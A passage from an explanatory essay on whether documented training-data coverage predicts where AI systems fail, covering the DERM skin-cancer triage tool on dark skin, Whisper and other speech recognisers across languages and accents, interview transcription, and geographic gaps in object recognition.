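DERM's measured sensitivity in skin types V and VI was 100%, because it caught one cancer out of one. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is the sensitivity at which this result would have a 2.5% chance of happening. With one cancer, that chance equals the sensitivity, so even a system that caught one cancer in 40 would be consistent with the data.

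Suppose the NHS wanted to show that DERM's sensitivity in these patients is at least 95%. A system with exactly 95% sensitivity has a 0.95^*n* chance of catching *n* cancers in a row, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. The NHS would therefore need to test DERM on 59 cancers with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

At one cancer per 94 lesions, 59 cancers would require about 5,500 diagnosed lesions on skin types V and VI. Hospitals with the same recorded mix of patients would need about half a million lesions across all skin types to reach that number. These figures are rough, because a rate based on one cancer could easily be several times too high or too low.

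### The dispute over missing outcomes

Thomas and colleagues concluded that DERM had performed well enough to discharge low-risk patients without a second read. In a commentary on the paper, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) objected that DERM had assessed only 75% of the 14,500 cases and that the paper didn't break down the reasons for excluding the rest. They also noted that the share of cases with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham when version B came into use, and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. A software update can't change how many patients have cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, so that cancers were missing from the analysis.

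Their third objection concerned atypical moles, which are hard to tell from melanoma. The paper's specificity for benign lesions excluded them. In Birmingham, version B labelled only 78 of 193 atypical moles as non-malignant.

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, supplied the missing breakdown of the 3,575 lesions that DERM had not assessed, including 786 too large for the lens and 435 on nails, palms, soles or mucous membranes. They argued that these exclusions were part of the device's approved use and did not bias the results. They partly conceded the point about missing outcomes, accepting that fuller follow-up might reveal more missed cancers, particularly from the second period. They maintained that sensitivity in the first period was also strong, and that it was right to keep atypical moles on the urgent pathway.

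The authors had a commercial interest in the answer. Dan Mullarkey and Dilraj Kalsi of Skin Analytics drafted the reply and had also co-written the original study. Their co-authors included Lucy Thomas, a hospital doctor in London, and Chris Hyde, who specialises in evaluating medical tests at the University of Exeter. The company supplied the product, the second readers and part of the analysis, though these ties don't make the figures wrong.

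Missing diagnoses could affect DERM's measured sensitivity far more for dark skin than overall. DERM assessed 159 lesions on skin types V and VI, and 65 of them had no final diagnosis. One missed cancer among those 65 would cut the measured sensitivity for these skin types from 100% to 50%, but would barely change the overall figure of 97%.

The benign diagnoses are also a problem, because Thomas and colleagues required a biopsy only for cancers and accepted a dermatologist's opinion for benign lesions. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistook a cancer for a harmless spot, it would count as a correct clearance unless the patient came back. No patient discharged under either version had returned with cancer by the time of the analysis. But NICE regards skin cancer as harder to detect in black or brown skin, so such errors are more likely to stay hidden in these patients, about whom least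 is known.

### Later counts by skin type

Skin Analytics later reported more cases in its comments on draft guidance, which NICE collected in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024). The company said DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on skin of types V and VI and caught all 27 cancers, but it gave no figure for false alarms in these patients.

An outside evaluation by the consultancy Unity Insights and the University of Surrey also found no missed cancers in skin types V and VI, though those types made up only 4.1% of the cases it examined. In its summary, NIHR ARC KSS, a regional health research body, describes the comparison between skin types as exploratory.

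Catching 27 out of 27 is much better evidence than catching one out of one. The 95% interval is now 87% to 100%. The table shows how often systems of different quality would produce a perfect score.

| True sensitivity | Catches 1 of 1 | Catches 27 of 27 | Catches 59 of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 25% | 5% |
| 97% | 97% | 44% | 17% |
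| 99% | 99% | 76% | 55% |

It is now very unlikely that DERM fails on dark skin as badly as DeepDerm did in Diverse Dermatology Images, at least for the cancers that doctors found. A smaller gap is still possible. If DERM caught 90% of cancers in these patients and 97% in everyone else, its miss rate would be more than three times as high in these patients, yet it would still have a 6% chance of catching all 27 cancers. The last column shows that even a good system, one that catches 97% of cancers, would fail the 59-cancer test five times in six.

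*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues at Skin Analytics, reports a negative predictive value of 99.5% for all skin cancers. This is the share of patients cleared of cancer who don't have it, and it is easy to misread because it is high whenever cancer is rare. Among the 1,981 lesions on skin types V and VI, a system that cleared every lesion would have scored 98.6%.

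### What NICE and NHS England decided

In its draft guidance, NICE's committee recommended more research before hospitals used DERM routinely. Skin Analytics and NHS England objected. The company argued that delay would itself harm patients with dark skin, because they are more likely than white patients to have their cancers diagnosed through slow, non-urgent waiting lists, and DERM could free appointments for those lists. It reported that 67.3% of white patients with skin cancer were diagnosed through the urgent pathway, compared with 48.9% of Black patients. This gap is a reason to add dermatology appointments, but it doesn't show that DERM works on dark skin.

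An appeal panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's own framework for early decisions. The final guidance, in May 2025, allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence, on the condition that a healthcare professional should also review the cases of people with black or brown skin. The committee accepted that the company's data suggested similar accuracy in these patients, but judged that there was too little data to be sure.

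NICE revised its evidence requirements in March 2026. The updated *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) defines black or brown skin as Fitzpatrick types V and VI and lists accuracy in patients with these skin types as essential evidence. Without this evidence, the committee can't recommend DERM for routine use. NICE made the comparison between DERM and remote assessment by dermatologists a lower priority, and asked for data both with and without a second read. It also revised its advice on measuring skin colour with a spectrophotometer after feedback about clinical practice. Several people had objected during the consultation that few clinics have one.

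NHS England recommends a second read for the same patients throughout the three years, but states that DERM's performance in them "is similar to the broader population". The count of 27 out of 27 is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it. The only detailed figures on false alarms, from 2021 and 2022, suggest that its performance in these patients differs.

The second read is a precaution that takes up little of the time DERM saves, because types V and VI make up about 3.5% of patients in hospitals using DERM, by Skin Analytics' count. It depends on staff recording the skin type. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes software that automatically sends these patients for review when DERM would otherwise discharge them, but the software can't do this if the skin type is blank. The company also points out that NICE's advice is guidance that hospitals can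 weigh locally, and that DERM's regulatory approval covers unsupervised discharge for every skin type.

### DermaSensor in the United States

In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that analyses how a lesion scatters light. Górecki, Tatka and Brusey (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, call it the first AI-powered dermatology device approved by the FDA. Its maker had more evidence on darker skin than the DERM trial provided. MassDevice reports that 276 of the 1,005 patients in one DermaSensor study had skin types IV to VI, and the device detected 48 skin cancers in this group.

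The company reported a sensitivity of 96% for skin types I to III and 92% for types IV to VI, according to Medical Device Network. The darker group had about 50 cancers, so the system missed roughly four of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 98%. The study therefore rules out a very large gap but not a moderate one. It also combines type IV with types V and VI, so a good result for type IV could hide a poor one for the other two. The FDA still required the company to run further clinical tests after launch, The Hospitalist reported.

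### A forecast of ignorance

The DERM trial covered skin types V and VI thinly, so a test of whether coverage statements predict failures would check whether DERM later failed patients with these skin types. In 2022, hospital records were not enough to tell whether it had missed cancers in these patients, and two years later they gave only a partial answer. Skin cancer is rare in patients with dark skin, so the trial found few cases to test DERM on, and the hospitals then found few cases in which it could fail. The coverage gap did correctly predict that DERM's sensitivity in these patients would be unknown for years after launch.

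While nobody knows whether DERM misses cancers on dark skin, a second read protects patients as evidence accumulates. Withdrawing the system would stop hospitals from gathering that evidence. But the second read will help answer the question only if hospitals record each patient's skin type and follow up those they discharge. If DERM were known to miss cancers on dark skin, hospitals would have reason to stop using it for those patients until the company had fixed it.

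The NHS may already have enough patients to test DERM on skin types V and VI. One hospital clinician told NICE that gathering the cases would take many years, but Skin Analytics' service has assessed more than 260,000 NHS patients since 2020, according to its *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK*. If 3.5% of them had skin types V or VI, and cancer was as common in that group as among the 1,981 lesions, the group would have had roughly 100 cancers, even after excluding lesions that DERM can't assess. That is more than the 59 needed if DERM misses none, and about enough if it misses one. However, the cases span several versions of the software, and only those with a recorded skin type are usable.

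## Do documented hours and accents predict whom speech recognition mishears?

Hospitals using DERM found too few cancers on dark skin to show how reliably DERM detects them. Speech recognition errors are far easier to count, because anyone with recordings and correct transcripts can quickly measure a system's word error rate. Researchers have therefore compared documentation with results across dozens of languages and accents. Published training hours predict differences between languages fairly well, but developers seldom document the English accents in their training data.

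### Training hours and errors across languages

The best example of a coverage statement that predicts errors comes from OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on audio and matching transcripts from the internet. The conference version of their paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, lists the hours of transcribed speech for each language, from 438,218 for English and 23,446 for Chinese down to 0.1 for Burmese.

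Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on FLEURS, a collection of the same sentences spoken in 102 languages. They compared the logarithm of each language's error rate with the logarithm of its training hours and found a squared correlation of 0.83. On that scale, hours account for 83% of the variation between languages. Error halves each time the hours increase 16-fold, which gives a simple formula:

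error in language A ≈ error in language B × (hours of B / hours of A)^(1/4)

For example, Whisper was trained on 4,278 hours of Polish and had a word error rate of 5.4% in that language. It was trained on 266 hours of Norwegian, about a sixteenth as much, so the formula predicts twice the error rate, or 10.8%. The actual rate was 9.5%. The table gives more predictions based on the Polish result.

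| | Training hours | Predicted error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 8,573 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Korean | 7,993 | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Norwegian | 266 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Macedonian | 16 | 21.8% | 16.5% |
| Icelandic | 16 | 21.8% | 38.2% |

The formula is accurate for Portuguese and Norwegian. But Whisper made more than twice as many errors in Icelandic as in Macedonian with the same amount of training data, and three times as many in Korean as the formula predicts. So even an unusually detailed coverage statement gives only a rough idea of the size of a performance gap.

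Hours are better at picking out the languages that Whisper serves badly. Suppose a reader flags every language with fewer than 100 hours, and counts an error rate above 20% as a failure. The result for 42 languages with published hours and FLEURS scores is:

| | Error above 20% | Error of 20% or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 hours | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| 100 hours or more | 0 | 20 | 20 |
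| Total | 18 | 24 | 42 |

The flag catches all 18 failures and wrongly marks 4 of the 24 other languages, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83%. When the limit for failure is tightened to 10% error, it catches 22 of 27 failures with no false alarms. The 42 languages leave out Hebrew, a known exception with an error rate of 27.1%, so the flag would probably perform slightly worse on the full list.

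A reader could have guessed without documentation that Whisper would probably do better in Spanish than in Burmese. The documented hours are more useful where the obvious guess is wrong. Bengali has many times more speakers than Catalan, but Whisper was trained on 1.3 hours of Bengali and 1,883 hours of Catalan. Its error rate was 104.1% in Bengali and 7.3% in Catalan (the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors).

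Radford and colleagues published the training hours and the results together, so nobody had to predict the results from the hours in advance. The obvious next test would be to predict a later version's errors from its training hours, but the model card for large-v3 doesn't list those hours by language.

### Why some languages miss the trend

Many of the languages with much higher error than their hours predicted, including Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data. Radford and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: Whisper may learn less about these languages from the others, its way of splitting text into pieces may suit their scripts badly, or their transcripts may be worse. The first would fit the finding from image models that a group's own examples matter most when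 the model can't learn what it needs from other groups. Whisper could have learned some of what it needed for Macedonian, a Slavic language, from the thousands of hours of Russian and Polish. But Icelandic is related to German, Swedish and English, so distance between language families doesn't explain every case where hours predicted error poorly.

Whisper can also translate speech into English, but the documented hours predict translation quality much less well. Radford and colleagues measured that quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a human translation. The squared correlation between hours and BLEU was only 0.24.

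One reason documented hours can fail to predict performance is that the recordings may be mislabeled, as happened with Welsh. Welsh is listed with 8,263 hours of translation data, more than French or Spanish, yet Whisper scored only 13 BLEU on it, compared with 31 on Norwegian, which had 322 hours. Radford and colleagues found that most of the Welsh data was English speech with English captions, which the language identification software had mistaken for Welsh. A reader relying on the published hours would have expected Welsh to be among Whisper's best languages for translation.

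The relation between hours and errors is also a poor guide to what more data would achieve, because languages with many hours differ in other ways from those with few. The formula implies that raising Icelandic from 16 hours to 256 would halve its error rate, but a comparison between languages can't establish this. Radford and colleagues tested the effect of more data by training a medium-sized model on between 0.5% and 100% of the total. When the total rose 16-fold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, the average error across languages fell from 92.4% to 36.4%, a bigger improvement than the formula predicts. A further 12.5-fold increase should have reduced it to about 19%, but it fell only to 29.2%. They suggest that the model may have needed longer training to benefit from the extra data, or that the gains from adding data were nearly exhausted. The experiment increased the data for every language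 at once, so it doesn't show what adding only Icelandic would do.

### One figure for all of English

The same method can't show how well Whisper understands Scottish or Nigerian speakers, because the list has a single figure for English. OpenAI collected the audio from the internet, where few uploads label the speaker's accent. Common Voice does ask its volunteers for their accents, but researchers struggle to sort the answers into groups.

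Yet the differences within English can be as large as those between languages. Radford and colleagues also tested Whisper on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches with a separate section for English spoken with other European accents. The table compares the smallest Whisper model with large-v2, which is about 40 times its size.

| | Training hours | Error, smallest model | Error, large-v2 |
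|---|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| English with other European accents | Unknown | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| Polish | 4,278 | 31.4% | 7.8% |
| Croatian | 91 | 72.4% | 16.1% |

Large-v2 had a higher error rate on accented English than on 11 of the 15 other languages tested, including Croatian, for which Whisper had 91 hours of training data. The larger model made far fewer errors than the smaller one in most languages, but hardly any fewer in accented English. This might be partly because of mistakes in the reference transcripts, which no model could overcome. Even so, the hours of English training data did not predict the high error rate.

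Researchers have occasionally found a substitute for documented hours per accent. In *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System*, Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2021) studied a model trained on 44,500 hours of English audiobooks without accent labels. The volunteers who read the books had listed their accents on a wiki, which included 48 speakers from the United States and Canada and 26 from the United Kingdom, but only one or two each from countries such as India and the Philippines.

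Cámbara and colleagues then ran the model on about 321,000 labelled recordings from Common Voice. It did best on speakers from the United States, Canada, Ireland, England and New Zealand, and up to 10 percentage points worse on accents further from American and British English, such as those from Asia. A reader of the wiki would have predicted this pattern. But the accents with the most speakers are also similar to one another, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model did worse on Indian English because it was trained on few Indian speakers or because Indian English differs more from the speech it was trained on. The wiki also lists only speakers who chose to add themselves, and it doesn't give hours.

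Most English recordings in Common Voice are of speakers with accents from the United States or England. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025) cites a version in which nearly 70% of these recordings are labelled "United States English" and about 25% "England English". In the sample that Cámbara and colleagues used, the shares were roughly 53% and 15%, with another 11% from India. So if a developer writes only that a model was trained on Common Voice, readers can't be sure what share of the recordings had even the most common accents.

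### Does the gap close as systems improve?

The racial gap in speech recognition became widely known in 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues found that commercial systems made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers in the United States. In 2022, DiChristofano and colleagues found that performance also varied with a speaker's first language. Both studies compared performance across groups of speakers but did not compare it with documented training data, so they did not test whether a coverage statement would have predicted the gaps.

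Developers have since moved to much larger datasets. If these contain more of every accent, the gaps might shrink without anyone documenting or balancing the data. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this on 16 systems that eight organisations, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and NVIDIA, released between 2021 and 2025. They used eight test sets from four collections of accented speech, none of which the developers had used in their published evaluations. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error.

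The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese-accented English in readings from *The Little Prince*. Newer systems had significantly smaller gaps in only two of the eight sets. In the British and Irish set, the gap then started growing again, and the newest system had a gap equal to the 9-point average. In the other, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points.

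With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must be stronger than about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate improvement in the other six sets could have gone undetected. Choosing the worst accent in each set also makes the gaps larger than most speakers would experience. The results rule out a reliable, rapid improvement for the worst-served accents, but a slow improvement is still possible.

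The largest setback was 65 points, from Whisper large-v2 (December 2022) to Meta's MMS (May 2023), which made far more errors on short sentences by English speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda. Different companies make the two systems, so no customer experienced this drop by installing an update. But a buyer who assumed the later system was at least as good could have made a serious mistake.

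Meta designed MMS to transcribe over a thousand languages, and its Omnilingual system, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600. Yet Omnilingual's error rate on spontaneous Korean-accented English was 15.4 points higher than that of an NVIDIA system released four months earlier. On Irish English, its error rate was 5.7 points higher than that of a Google system released the month before. In one recording, Omnilingual transcribed "gratuitous violence" as "gratuitous flylence". A buyer can't treat the number of languages a system covers as evidence of how well it transcribes the accents within one of them.

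Some of these figures come from very few speakers. The collection with the Nkore speakers has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five per background. The spontaneous recordings come from 22 speakers with six accents, and the only mainstream American speaker is one of the study's authors. The sentences in the Nkore test are also short, so a couple of wrong words can produce a high error rate. NVIDIA's system transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", which is an error rate of 50% for that sentence.

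There is better evidence that when a later system does worse than an earlier one, error generally rises more for the worst-served accents. Metzger and colleagues averaged these increases across every pair of systems where they occurred. In one set, the average was 3.9 points for mainstream American speakers and 11.4 for Vietnamese-accented ones. The difference was in the same direction in all eight sets and statistically significant in six. Part of it may come from how they chose the accents, since a single very bad result raises an accent's average error, making the accent more likely to be selected.

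Developers were unlikely to notice these setbacks. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 uses of English test sets in the systems' reports, and only 12 of those uses involved a set chosen to represent different accents. Whisper's report included four such sets, while the MMS and Omnilingual reports included none. They also point out that the MMS report gave one average for all of Common Voice, where minority accents of English make up such a small part that even a large failure on them would hardly change the score.

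Most recordings in these tests are of people reading aloud. *Earnings-22* (2022) instead used conference calls in which companies from around the world discussed their results in English. Rev, a transcription company, found significantly higher error for companies from Asia than for those from English-speaking countries, and weaker evidence of a gap for regions where people speak Romance languages. Rev inferred accents from the location of a company's headquarters. This is wrong for some speakers, but in earlier work it agreed with a manual check of a random sample of calls.

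### Smaller gaps that look larger

The same results can support different conclusions about whether the gap is growing. In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (August 2025), Roll and Graham tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English and concluded that the gap between native and non-native speakers, measured as a ratio, widens as models improve. The table shows their results for two Whisper models on the Speech Accent Archive, in which every speaker reads the same paragraph.

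| | Smallest Whisper model | Large Whisper model |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Non-native speakers | 11.9% | 4.2% |
| Gap in points | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Non-native error divided by native error | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Non-native speakers' error rate fell from 11.9% with the small model to 4.2% with the large one. The gap between them and native speakers shrank by more than half in percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates grew from 3.3 to 4.7. For someone deciding whether the transcripts are good enough to use, the lower error rate matters more than the ratio. The ratio is more relevant where people compete, because a job applicant may lose out to another whose transcript has fewer mistakes.

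These error rates are probably lower than the models would have on other recordings, because the paragraph has been online for years and the models may have learned it. The large model's error rate was 12.8% on recordings of English learners using a practice website.

### Speakers, hours and number of accents

If developers documented accents, they would have to decide what to count. Yong and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test which properties of training data help a model transcribe accents absent from that data. They fine-tuned Meta's multilingual speech model on at most a few dozen hours of new speech. For English, they trained it on American speakers and tested it on people whose first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese. For Spanish, they trained it on Mexican speakers and tested it on speakers from Spain. For Mandarin, they trained it on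 speakers from one Chinese province and tested it on speakers from seven others.

The experiment kept the total amount of speech fixed and varied the number of speakers. The table gives character error rates, which count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

| | Total speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
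| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Adding speakers reduced errors in all three languages, even though the added speakers had the same accent as the others. Adding hours without adding speakers didn't always help. When Yong and colleagues trained a model on a single American, its errors on American speech kept falling as they added recordings, up to 40 hours, but its error rate on the non-native accents stayed at around 20%. A model trained on 20 minutes of speech from each of 15 Americans did better than one trained on 40 hours from a single American. A coverage statement that gave hours but not the number of speakers would wrongly suggest that the 40-hour model was better.

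Yong and colleagues also replaced some speakers with people who had other accents, keeping the number of speakers and hours the same. They found little benefit and concluded that developers with small budgets should recruit more speakers before trying to vary their accents. That conclusion holds only for accents missing from the training data. The English experiment had 20 speakers, and the at most four who were not American had Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand accents, which may teach a model little about Vietnamese-accented English.

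Adding speech in the accents that the system's users will have is more effective. In *Accented Speech Recognition* (Aksënova, Chen and colleagues, 2022), Google researchers collected about 45 hours of accented speech from public sources and added such speech to a model's training data. The model's error rate on accented speech fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while its error rate on ordinary short queries stayed at 6.7%. Some of the improvement may have come from matching the microphones and style of the test recordings as well as the accents, because the training and test speech came from the same kinds of sources.

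A model can also learn about accents from speech that nobody has transcribed or labelled. Aksënova and colleagues compared four models that had the same 5,000 hours of transcribed speech but different earlier training. On speakers of about 200 first languages, the error rate was 8.2% with no earlier training, 5.4% after training on untranscribed audiobooks, and 4.7% after training on untranscribed YouTube audio. A further round of training on YouTube speech reduced it to 4.0%. Documentation of the 5,000 hours would have been identical for all four models, but the best made about half as many errors on accented speech as the worst.

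The YouTube training helped less with African American English. The error rate fell from 17.5% to 12.5% on recordings from Atlanta, but only from 24.7% to 20.3% on recordings from Princeville, North Carolina. Princeville speakers use more features of the dialect, including its grammar and vocabulary, so recognising their pronunciation may not be enough.

Broad training data seems to reduce errors that benchmark scores can't reveal. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper, which was trained on a wide range of internet audio, with a model that had learned to transcribe from audiobooks. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings, but in interviews with African Americans, Whisper's error rate was 16.2% and the other model's was 35.6%. The documented difference in their sources predicted this gap much better than their equal test scores did. The models also differed in design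 and training method, so the sources may not explain the whole gap.

### Supported accents and first languages

According to slides by Choe (2022), the commercial service Otter supplies transcription for Zoom and lists the varieties of English it supports. That list is close to a coverage statement for accents. In *Training and typological bias in ASR performance for world Englishes*, Chan, Choe and colleagues (2022) tested Otter on speakers of 24 varieties, 21 of them non-native. A subset of about 1,200 speakers had a balance of supported and unsupported varieties.

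Otter made fewer errors on the varieties it lists as supported, as a customer would expect. This comparison is the closest thing in speech recognition to a direct test of whether documented accents predict performance. But the list gives no hours or speaker numbers, so a customer can use it to predict only which group will do better, not by how much. Otter might also have listed varieties because its software already handled them well. In that case the list would reflect good performance without explaining it, though a customer could still rely on it.

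Otter made more errors with people whose first language is tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, whether or not it supported their variety. In tonal languages, the pitch of a syllable can change a word's meaning. Roll and Graham later found the same pattern in NVIDIA's Canary-1B model. Its average error was about 10% for speakers of tonal languages and 5.5% for speakers of languages that use stress, as English does.

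Chan and colleagues treat this as evidence that including more varieties in training may not be enough. Their result shows that whether a variety is supported doesn't fully explain the errors. It can't show that tone causes them, because Mandarin and Vietnamese also differ from English in their consonants and in how syllables end. The supported varieties may also have had very different amounts of training data. If Otter's system had been trained on 1,000 hours of German-accented English and 10 hours of Vietnamese-accented English, the company could truthfully have listed both as supported.

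The Whisper results also suggest that a language's error rate depends on how much training data it has and, it seems, on how much it has in common with the other languages. A useful forecast for accents would need both kinds of information, but developers rarely publish how much data they have for each accent, and there is no agreed measure of how similar accents are.

### Transcripts of job interviews

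Speech recognition can affect someone's livelihood when an employer uses it to transcribe job interviews. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) investigates how Australian employers use AI to screen applicants, including in video interviews. Sheard interviewed 18 human resources professionals, 13 of whom had used AI recruitment systems at their companies, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. She also examined public material from two prominent vendors, as she explains in Pursuit's *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem*.

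HireVue, an American company and one of the vendors, has published figures on both its data and its errors. Nearly 80% of its data on job applicants came from North America and 6% from Australia and New Zealand. White applicants made up 36% of the total. HireVue reported a word error rate below 10% for speakers of US English and a higher rate for non-native speakers. Sheard argues that the risk of discrimination is high when employers use such a system in countries that are poorly represented in its training data.

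The speakers with the lower error rate come from the region that supplied most of the data, so the two sets of figures agree in direction, but they describe different software. HireVue gets its transcripts from an outside provider, while the applicant data describes the people HireVue's own system learned from. The provider could have trained its speech recogniser on thousands of hours of Australian speech or on none. The Abuja hospital in Bender and Friedman's invented example had the same problem with an undocumented component.

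The groups don't match either. The share of applicants from Australia and New Zealand includes both people who grew up speaking English and people who learned it as adults, and the share who are white doesn't indicate accent. An employer in Sydney can't combine these figures to find out how well the system will transcribe a nurse from Vietnam. Sheard notes that vendors usually acquire training data along with the AI models they buy from other companies, and lack the resources to audit it thoroughly.

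The published error rates come from tests, and their effect on hiring depends on how the employer uses the transcripts. In an applicant's two-minute answer of 300 words, an error rate of 10% means about 30 mistakes, and a rate of 20% means about 60. Mistakes in words such as "the" and "a" may not change the meaning, but the answer may look wrong if the software changes the name of a qualification or inserts words the applicant never spoke.

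The University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* describes an experiment by researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. Participants watched a video presentation with either accurate captions or automatic captions full of errors, and those who saw the errors rated the speaker as less clear and less knowledgeable. A recruiter reading an interview transcript might well react the same way, though the experiment didn't test recruitment, and scoring software may respond to errors differently from a person.

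Poor transcription is only one of the difficulties that automated interviews create for migrants. In SBS News' *'Algorithm discrimination'*, a woman who works with migrants and refugees describes the combined effect of interviewing in a second language and having little experience with digital tools. Even perfect transcripts would solve neither problem. Some objections to these systems don't concern speech. The American privacy group EPIC filed a complaint against HireVue in 2019 that, according to EPIC's *AI job recruitment tools could 'enable discrimination' against marginalised groups, research finds* (2025), was about the software's analysis of applicants' videos, which EPIC called "biased, unprovable and not replicable".

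Sheard's study identifies risks but does not count how many applicants the software misheard or how many missed out on a job as a result. It would be hard to count them from complaints. Sheard observes that job seekers tend not to see when these systems are used and find the results difficult to contest. An applicant who is rejected may never see the transcript, and so would have no reason to report an error.

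## Does the origin of training photographs predict where object recognition fails?

Object recognition software names the things in a photograph, such as a stove or a bar of soap. Developers usually train it on pictures from the web, most of which come from North America and Europe. Someone who knew this would expect more mistakes in photographs of kitchens in Nigeria or Nepal, and tests have found such mistakes. But photographs from poorer countries also tend to show poorer homes, darker rooms and different kinds of objects, so it is hard to tell how much a country's share of the training data contributes to the mistakes.

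### Where ImageNet and Open Images came from

ImageNet, a collection of labelled web images first released in 2009, became the standard dataset for training and testing object recognition. Open Images, released in 2016, added about 9 million more images. Neither dataset records the country each picture came from. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated the country from the text around each image and its web address. They were able to assign countries to about 2 million pictures in Open Images and a smaller share of the 14 million in ImageNet.

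| Share of located images | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 45% |
| India | 2% | 2.1% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

India and China have more than a third of the world's people. Shankar and colleagues' estimates of where ImageNet's images came from could be quite inaccurate, because the images whose origin they could identify may differ from the rest. Shankar and colleagues did not make ImageNet, and they published their estimates eight years after its release.

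To see whether the imbalance mattered, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms and other subjects from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet tended to label the bridegrooms as chain mail. A model trained on Open Images recognised American bridegrooms with high confidence, but its scores for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other categories, the scores were similar across countries. The test may understate the problem, because the people in Hyderabad used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and may never have shown them the pictures that are hardest for software to recognise.

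### Commercial systems in 2019

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, as available in February 2019, and a sixth system trained only on public data. They used 20,455 photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Annotators in the United States judged whether any of a system's top five guesses matched the object.

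Six object recognition systems were about 10% less accurate on photographs from households living on less than $50 a month than on those from households with more than $3,500. Their accuracy was about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. All six labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

DeVries and colleagues also mapped the origins of photographs in three public datasets, including ImageNet and Open Images, and found few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. The accuracy results follow the same general pattern. But the companies may have trained their products on other data, and the sixth system was trained on a fourth dataset that wasn't mapped. So the study doesn't compare any system's accuracy with the geographic coverage of its own training data.

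Counting pictures by country can also miss the effect of language, which DeVries and colleagues describe. Dataset makers usually searched the web with English words, and searching for the Hindi word for "wedding" returns visibly different pictures. A dataset could contain many photographs from India but few that Indians had labelled in their own languages.

### Two test collections and two sizes of gap

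The household photographs came from Dollar Street, a geodiverse benchmark, meaning a test set deliberately collected from many countries or income levels. Professional and volunteer photographers took the pictures to make "everyday life on different income levels understandable". The full collection has 38,479 images from 63 countries. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) gives the households' monthly incomes as $26.90 to $19,671, calculated from their self-reported income and consumption.

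*GeoDE*, a later benchmark, is more uniform. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 workers to photograph 40 kinds of object in six regions, mainly in 19 countries. Workers had to use good light, keep the object in full view and make it fill at least a quarter of the picture. The researchers looked for objects whose appearance varies around the world. One method was to train a model on pictures from every region but one, test it on the missing region and note which labels it did badly on. They then dropped labels that workers couldn't photograph everywhere, such as camels. They collected 61,940 images at $1.08 each.

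The same models produce very different results on the two collections. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on both. The table compares ResNets, an older design, with the best of the CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions.

| Accuracy in Europe minus accuracy in Africa | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
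|---|---|---|
| ResNets, average | 14.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Best CLIP model | 17.0 points | 6.5 points |

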